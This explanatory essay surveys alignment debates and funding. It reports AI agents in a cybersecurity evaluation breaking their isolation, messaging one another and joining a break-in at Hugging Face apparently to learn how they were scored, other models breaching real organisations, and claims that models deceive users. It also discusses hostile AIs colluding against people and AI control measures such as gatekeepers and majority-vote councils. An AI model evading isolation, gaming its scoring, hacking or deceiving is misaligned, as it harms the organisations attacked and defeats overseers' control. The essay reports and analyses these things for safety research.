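His confidence comes largely from talking to models. He has questioned new ones about wisdom since GPT-2, and says the answers first began to impress him in 2025, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. He calls this evidence "radically empirical", but admits that he cannot transfer it to anyone else and says it would be wrong for others to update on how convinced he is. They have to rely on published experiments, which test models that are not yet superhuman. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer that this is why the field is still doing alignment "on easy mode".

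### Alfour's dissent

davidad and Alfour, in *Dialogue*, argued about all this in writing in January 2026. Gabriel Alfour runs projects that try to get people to coordinate on slowing AI. He thinks nobody, human or machine, has discovered a natural abstraction of good. People reason fairly well about situations close to their ordinary experience, he says, and their moral intuitions and systems fail badly outside it.

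If models had made the discovery, Alfour would expect them to be able to identify which constitutions are strictly better than others, for instance, or to settle questions about abortion in a way that most moral experts would accept. Dalrymple replied that mathematicians worked out the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined an integral. He predicts that AI will largely dissolve the classic moral dilemmas by 2032. People can at least check this prediction, but by his own timetable the dangerous systems will arrive first.

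Alfour also argues that a model can learn what people think is good more easily than it can learn what is good. A model that learned only what people think is good would seem wiser with every release, and its failures would become harder to notice. He said Claude Opus was already very deceptive, both in conversation and when writing code. Dalrymple agreed that models often try to deceive their users. He attributed this to their training and to hostile instructions, which he thinks hide a more truthful tendency.

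Alfour argues that anyone who spends a long time with something changes to fit it, forming new associations, developing a taste for it and starting to care about its approval. He thinks intelligence doesn't prevent this. Dalrymple accepted much of the argument. He said he would have stayed away from language models if protecting his own judgement were his first concern, and he would like some people to avoid them altogether as a safeguard. But he also thinks it takes more than 1,000 hours with such models to get a good sense of a new one quickly. If so, the people best placed to judge a new model are also those whom language models have had the most chance to influence.

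In the comments, Dalrymple advised users to insist on honesty and learn to detect increasingly subtle deceptions. Alfour called this harmful advice, because a person who stops finding lies may only have reached the limit of what they can detect. This is the old problem with testing, and Dalrymple had once proposed to solve it with proofs. (He replied that he still finds subtle deceptions every day.)

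Dalrymple could still be right about the models even though they may have influenced him, but that possible influence makes his confidence poor evidence for anyone else, as he says himself. Another commenter raised a simpler possibility, that a model may know what good means and not care about it.

Dalrymple and Alfour also disagree about what to do. Dalrymple argued that existing systems are dangerous enough in areas such as hacking and biology that freezing AI at its present level would probably go badly. A year earlier he would not have favoured pressing on, but he now argued that "the only way out is through". Alfour thought it irresponsible to stake humanity's future on reasoning so far removed from anything people can check.

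### Agents that acted without permission

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models, including Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

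Dalrymple does not mention the Hugging Face attack in the interview, but some of it fits his account. He expects rogue AI and a good deal of damage from cyberattacks, and he would predict that training that rewards passing tests produces agents preoccupied with their score. He had also singled out Opus 4.7 as a step in the wrong direction. An optimist can add that the failures were discovered while the systems were still too weak to do irreparable harm. *My p(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is very pessimistic but draws a little hope from this, because it suggests that the risks will emerge gradually instead of all at once.

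The attack is harder to reconcile with Dalrymple's answer to unreliable agents. He suggests that 20 AIs could work together and decide by majority vote. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning bad on a given day, he says, a majority will never do so together. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least 11 of the 20 fail on the same day is less than one in 10^27. But if they all share one flaw that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing each day, they have about a 31 per cent chance of failing together within a year. In METR's account, a majority of the agents, about 58 per cent, joined the attack. Dalrymple would say that his council needs different models with different instructions, and that a hacking evaluation is a special case. Both points are fair, but the plan then depends on how different the members' flaws are.

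Pessimists think good behaviour by today's models is weak evidence of how superhuman ones would behave, so they can't treat every piece of bad behaviour in these incidents as decisive either. They can fairly say that a failure under easy conditions is stronger evidence than a success. If developers cannot keep hundreds of present-day agents inside an evaluation, that is a reason to doubt that they would contain much cleverer ones.

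### Proofs between AIs

Dalrymple still wants proofs, but now he expects AIs to be their main users. Adapting the opening of *Anna Karenina*, he argues that good AIs are all good in the same way, while each rogue AI is rogue in its own way. He therefore thinks good AIs should be able to form a much stronger coalition than the rogues, but only if they can prove things to one another. The members would earn money by writing business software and spend some of their time on public goods, such as verified operating systems for phones. He admits that his strategy has "a bit of a gap" in explaining how the coalition would get started.

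The agents could exchange proof-carrying code of the kind that Tegmark and Omohundro favour. For example, one agent might write a payment program for another, with a proof that the program sends money only to accounts on an approved list. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the second agent sees the whole proof. MIRI's difficulty was with trusting proofs that another agent had not yet found.

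The second agent also has to know that the proof is about the program the first agent is running. ARIA lists this among its open problems, since a proof is useful only to people who have good reason to think it describes the system they are dealing with. The first agent may also want to keep its code secret. ARIA points to zero-knowledge proofs, which can convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, but says that researchers still have to adapt them to the scale of this problem.

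A pessimist could accept all of this and still object that the agents' proofs cover programs but not the agents themselves. Proving that the first agent is good would need a formal definition of "good" and a way to check the billions of numbers inside a neural network, and nobody has either. The coalition would have to choose its members on other evidence, such as the impressions Dalrymple forms in conversation, and could therefore admit a hostile AI that supplied flawless programs.

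Hostile AIs could use the same proofs. Two AIs with different aims and no reason to trust each other could verify the terms of a bargain and divide the gains. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent systems to cooperate against people, and better proof tools would make that easier. ARIA plans to publish its toolkit openly, so it can't restrict the tools to AIs with good intentions.

The 2022 plan was meant to work whatever goals the AI had. The coalition, by contrast, needs many powerful AIs whose goals are already good, and proofs only help them work together. A pessimist would say this assumes that somebody has solved alignment. Dalrymple would answer that he concluded this from watching the models improve.

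Dalrymple traces his disagreement with Yudkowsky to moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If such truths exist, and minds that discover them are moved to act on them, a sufficiently intelligent AI might become good on its own. Dalrymple takes Yudkowsky to believe that there are millions of consistent sets of values and that being intelligent does not make a mind more likely to hold the human one. He recalls Yudkowsky saying, in conversations many years ago, that a coalition of mild, cooperative AIs might well form, but that stronger AIs pursuing a goal single-mindedly would overpower it.

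## Who is working on the pessimists' own problems

Until leaving in 2024, MIRI's agent foundations team studied questions such as whether an AI would keep its goals through repeated changes to itself. ARIA was starting a programme for theorists at about that time and could have taken over such questions, but it gave one of its 22 theory grants to somebody who works on them and most of the rest to people with other interests. Private donors and a different British fund now provide much of the remaining support for this work.

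### Five old problems and 22 grants

ARIA asked its theory teams to define languages for world models, specifications, controllers and certificates. The task doesn't require them to work out what an agent is or why it would keep its goals. The table compares the task and the titles of the 22 projects with five problems that MIRI's theorists considered central.

| MIRI's problem | Nearest project on ARIA's list | How near |
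|---|---|---|
| Why an agent should trust a more capable successor | Vanessa Kosoy's "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety" | Touched |
| How to judge a mathematical claim before proving it | Kosoy's project | Touched |
| How an agent can reason about a world that contains it | Kosoy's project | Addressed |
| How to build an agent that accepts correction (corrigibility) | None | Absent |
| How a goal stays the same when the agent or its picture of the world changes | Fernando Rosas's project on world models at several scales | Touched at most |

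Some projects have titles that make them sound closer to MIRI's work than they probably are. One example is Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey's "Quantitative Predicate Logic as a Foundation for Verified ML". A quantitative logic can express how nearly a neural network meets a requirement, for instance when a robot that should stay 2 metres from people comes within 1.9. MIRI's question was instead about belief in unproved claims, such as that some very distant digit of pi is a 7.

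Rosas's project may be more relevant. MIRI's imaginary diamond-maker had to work out what counted as a carbon atom again after it learned that atoms have parts, and a theory that connects coarse descriptions with finer ones might help with that. But ARIA wants the theory for people who model power grids and supply chains, and those people can decide for themselves what a term in the model refers to.

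The gaps in ARIA's list follow from the gatekeeper's design. Every new controller needs its own certificate, so nobody has to rely on their trust in the previous one. A backup takes over whether or not the AI accepts correction. People write the specification and store it outside the AI, so a change in the AI's goals doesn't change the specification. If gatekeepers worked and everyone with a dangerous AI used one, MIRI's five problems could be solved later.

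That was a good reason to leave them out in 2024, but it is weaker now because ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* treats timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely. Dalrymple now hopes for a coalition of good AIs, which would require solving two of the problems in the table, how members stay good as they improve themselves and how they judge one another's successors.

### Learning from incomplete hypotheses

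Infra-Bayesianism, the framework that Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, is the clearest overlap between ARIA's programme and MIRI's old research. It starts from a weakness in ordinary Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner has a list of complete hypotheses, each giving a probability to everything the learner might observe, and shifts its belief towards those that predict well. The usual guarantees assume that one of these hypotheses is true. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, call this assumption unrealistic for an agent in the physical world, because an exact description of the world would be far too complex for the agent to compute.

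Their remedy is to let a hypothesis describe only part of the world. Suppose a street trader chooses each morning between the market and the station, and has two hypotheses:

- M: the market always brings in at least £60 a day, and the station at least £20.
- S: the station always brings in at least £80 a day, and the market at least £10.

Neither hypothesis gives a probability for any particular day's takings or explains why they vary. The cause could be the weather, or a rival who watches where she goes and tries to ruin her trade.

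She goes to the station, because she is guaranteed the most there if S is true. If she ever takes less than £80 there, S is false, and she moves to the market for good. If M is true, this mistake costs her at most £40, because she takes at least £20 on the bad day when she could have counted on £60. If she always takes £80 or more at the station, she may never learn which hypothesis is true, but she doesn't need to, because she is earning more than the £60 guaranteed under M.

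Appel and Kosoy make this exact with sets of probability distributions. Write h(x) for the set that hypothesis h allows when the learner picks option x. The value of the option is the lowest average reward that any distribution in the set would give:

v(x) = the minimum of E_P[reward] over all P in h(x)

Let V be the value of the best option under the true hypothesis. The learner's regret after T rounds is T × V minus its expected total reward. Regret measures how much worse the learner does than someone who knew the true hypothesis from the start and prepared for the worst case.

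The trader's regret never exceeds £40, because her hypotheses set a firm minimum for every day. If they limited only the average, one poor day might be bad luck, and she would need longer to learn. In many such problems the best achievable regret grows roughly with the square root of T. If her regret were £10 × √T, it would average £1 a day over 100 days, but only 10p a day over 10,000 days.

Two learners who study each other especially need incomplete hypotheses. Suppose Alice assumes that Bob follows one of ten simple rules, and Bob assumes the same about Alice. A program that can work out which of the ten rules an opponent follows and play well against it is probably more complicated than any of the ten. If both use such a program, both assumptions are false. They can add such programs to the list, but they may then need a still more complicated program to learn from the longer list. In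 *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) call the task of finding a natural list that avoids this the "grain of truth problem", and say that it remains open despite some progress. With incomplete hypotheses, Alice can avoid much of the difficulty, because she can learn some limits on what Bob does without a full theory of him.

This is close to MIRI's question about an agent inside its environment. The trader's rival may be as clever as she is and may be modelling her too, but her guarantee still holds if his actions stay within the limits of a true hypothesis.

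### What the theory can do so far

Appel and Kosoy worked out which collections of hypotheses a learner can learn from at a reasonable rate, meaning that its regret over T steps grows no faster than T raised to some fixed power below 1. They did not limit the amount of computation, so a learner could satisfy their theorem and still take far too long to choose each action to be usable.

Kosoy and Pathak work on the computational side of bandits, a standard problem named after slot machines, in which a learner repeatedly picks an option and sees what happens. They consider only cases in which the rewards and the limits on average outcomes follow linear equations. Their method's running time grows only as a power of the size of the problem, and its regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T. Apart from logarithmic factors, no method can make the regret grow more slowly.

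In a simpler version of their method, the learner repeats one option for a block of rounds and averages the results, which removes most of the noise. It keeps a set of outcomes it considers possible, shaped like a stretched sphere in many dimensions, and enlarges the set if an average falls outside it. Then it picks the option with the best guaranteed reward across the set, much as the trader began with the station. This version's regret grows as T to the power of two-thirds. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for the better method.

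Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several slight generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, so most computer scientists would expect that no fast method for solving them exists. The efficient case is therefore close to the limit of what a computer can solve quickly, and a theory of real agents will have to find other simplifications. They call the paper "a small step" towards the learning methods that alignment may need.

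The result also doesn't address the pessimists' main worry. The trader can afford to lose £40 because she can trade again the next day, and a bandit learner gets another choice in every round. Yudkowsky fears a mistake after which there are no more rounds. Kosoy's wider research agenda does include such "traps", her term for dangerous events that nobody can reverse, but low regret in a bandit problem doesn't show how to avoid one.

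### Kosoy's group and MIRI's former theorists

Kosoy and Appel work at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), a very small group. Kosoy's *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated appeal on the grant-making site Manifund, describes the goal as a mathematical theory of agents that would let researchers prove, under clearly stated assumptions, that a method of aligning AI works. Unlike ARIA's certificates, such a proof would concern how the AI learns and what it comes to pursue, which is much closer to what MIRI wanted.

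Besides traps, the agenda covers uncertainty about logical facts, recursive self-improvement and worlds with several agents, so it includes most of the problems in the table. Safeguarded AI became one of the agenda's sponsors through ARIA's grant. The influence has gone both ways, since Kosoy and Pathak cite Dalrymple for examples of situations where a single probability isn't enough.

Abram Demski, formerly of MIRI's agent foundations team, has continued to work on trust and self-modification, and describes his year in *Understanding Trust project update* (January 2026). His earlier paper with Hsia and Rapoport treated self-modification as a separate class of actions whose effects the agent knows for certain. *Communication & Trust* (2025) instead gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. For example, a robot that climbs a ladder to mend a roof may fall and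 damage its processor, which would modify the robot unintentionally. Demski calls the paper an incremental improvement. It does remove a convenient assumption, since an agent that is part of the world can't fully isolate its own workings from the effects of its actions.

Demski puts more hope in Condensation, Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts. He thinks researchers may soon be able to define agency, alignment and corrigibility in a way that still makes sense when an agent replaces its whole picture of the world, though he says this is only a hope for now. Defining "corrigible" this way poses the same difficulty as defining "carbon" for the diamond-maker. If Demski is right, someone could write the definition a verifier would need to check an AI for corrigibility.

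Few people publish on these subjects. The Shallow Review lists six papers for the learning-theoretic agenda, nine for a category on corrigibility and ten for theories of how different minds come to share concepts.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025, with ARIA among its backers. The fund addresses the pessimists' question more directly than ARIA does. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists two goals for it. The first is to find ways to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, which is also the purpose of a gatekeeper. The second is to find out how to design systems that don't try in the first place. Ammann has said that guaranteed-safe AI isn't meant to solve the second problem.

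The fund chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, Justine Brooks's announcement for the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, dates the awards to February 2026, so the grantees have had little time to produce results. Their plans still show what kind of understanding the fund is paying for.

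Ben Van Roy's project at Stanford may be the closest to the pessimists' concerns. According to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, he will develop a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned AI that poses a catastrophic risk. Yudkowsky's argument depends on the claim that training tends to do this, and he argues for it mostly with words and analogies. A good model might show when the claim is true, which could help either side.

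Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, also at Stanford, are studying how training searches among possible networks. Two training runs can produce different networks with equally good scores, and developers can't easily predict which they will get. The project uses a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. MIRI raised much the same issue about the evolved circuit that turned out to be a radio when it asked why anyone should expect a powerful search to find only acceptable solutions. But knowing the distribution makes training safer only if someone can tell which networks are dangerous.

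UK AISI also wants learning theorists to explain failures. Its *Learning Theory* describes a model that does well on its training measure and then acts unsafely in a different setting. AISI hopes to identify the main factors that influence what a model learns and let developers control them. Other projects are further from MIRI's list. For example, Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are using the economics of incentives to study what an AI should remember and what it should forget.

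AISI promised in its announcement to open another round of the fund in the summer of 2026, but a later version of UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says AISI is unlikely to run a similar programme that year. AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

### Scientist AI

One of the 60 grants went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, who co-authored the 2024 paper on guaranteed-safe AI. LawZero is building Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

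UK AISI describes two parts of the plan, one of which tracks where a piece of web data came from and how far to trust it. If a company claims that the diet it sells cures diabetes, the system should learn that the company made the claim, not that the diet works. LawZero hopes this will also keep the system from picking up bad behaviour from the people whose writing it learns from. Dalrymple, by contrast, now puts his hopes in what language models absorb from human writing.

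The other part divides the reasoning between a component that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, because a system without goals has no incentive to deceive anyone.

Scientist AI would avoid the problem of corrigibility if it worked, since a system without goals would not resist being switched off. But training for low agency requires some way to measure agency, and a poor measure could reward a system for hiding its goals. Demski's work on defining agency may therefore also matter to LawZero. The checker also gives much less certainty than ARIA's, because a neural network that judges arguments in English can make mistakes or be misled by a clever argument. But it can be applied to questions that nobody knows how to write in a formal language.

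### Where the money goes

The amounts in the table are in different currencies and cover different periods, and some of them overlap. For example, ARIA contributes to both the Alignment Project and CORAL.

| Recipient or fund | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | 2024 to the end of 2027 | ARIA |
| Its cybersecurity projects (part of the £59 million) | £22 million | Announced in 2026 | ARIA |
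| The Alignment Project | Over £27 million | First round, awarded in February 2026 | UK AISI |
| LawZero | One grant from the Alignment Project, worth £50,000 to £1 million | Awarded in February 2026 | UK AISI |
| MIRI | About $8 million, with $2.3 million classed as research | Projected budget for 2026 | MIRI's 2025 fundraising post |
| CORAL | About $400,000 | One year, undated | Kosoy |

The figure for LawZero is the range of the fund's grants, not the organisation's total budget. Only a small part of MIRI's research figure is for alignment theory.

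ARIA's £59 million comes to about £15 million a year, roughly fifty times what CORAL spends. CORAL's money came from five sources, including ARIA and MIRI. MIRI, which had given up most of its own theoretical work, paid its share directly to Kosoy. Kosoy also asked for money on Manifund to hire a third researcher, but raised nothing. CORAL seems to have grown anyway, since Vinayak Pathak listed it as an affiliation on the October 2026 paper.

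The Alignment Project's £27 million is also only partly for theory. AISI lists its research areas roughly from most theoretical to most empirical, and it welcomes experiments on existing models. Even so, the average grant is about £450,000, more than CORAL spends in a year.

### Recruitment or diversion

Public money has made the demand for guarantees more respectable. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* called the launch of the Alignment Project another endorsement of the alignment problem's legitimacy. Shafi Goldwasser, a Berkeley professor best known for her work in cryptography, advises the project, and UK AISI quotes her as saying that seeking provable guarantees of alignment is "absolutely fundamental" because AI is an attractive target for attackers. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University, says such guarantees suit situations where a solution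 must be "robust to optimization pressure", meaning it must survive a determined search for its weak points. Both are asking for guarantees of alignment itself, which is more than ARIA's programme offers or Yudkowsky requires.

OpenAI gives a reason for funding theory that pessimists could have given themselves. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains the company's £5.6 million contribution partly by the possibility that today's dominant methods will not scale as expected. In that case, OpenAI says, the world will need foundational and conceptual research from outside the companies that doesn't depend on the same ideas. A pessimist would probably reply that OpenAI still behaves as if the methods will work.

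A sceptic can reply that ARIA attracted theorists to problems other than the pessimists' own. A mathematician who wants to protect the world from AI may follow the grants, learn to model supply chains, and never hear of the diamond-maker.

But ARIA could have diverted these theorists only if they would otherwise have worked on MIRI's problems, and most of them probably wouldn't have. The grant recipients are largely category theorists and verification specialists who were already studying those subjects. The researcher who was already working on MIRI's problems received money to continue. ARIA can fairly be criticised for spending so little on agent foundations, but there is little sign that it took researchers away from the field.

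ALTER, the Israeli organisation that employs Kosoy, wrote in its mid-2025 update that its income from ARIA and other contracts was unrestricted and let it pursue projects its main grants did not cover. ALTER works mostly on AI policy, though, so this income did more for governance than for theory.

Theorists may find funding harder to get over the next two years. ALTER (2026) expects Kosoy's funding, from "AISI / ARIA" and Open Philanthropy, to last until about the end of 2027, when Safeguarded AI also ends. Demski had grants and donations for 2025 and 2026, and in January 2026 he was inviting donors to fund his work in 2027.
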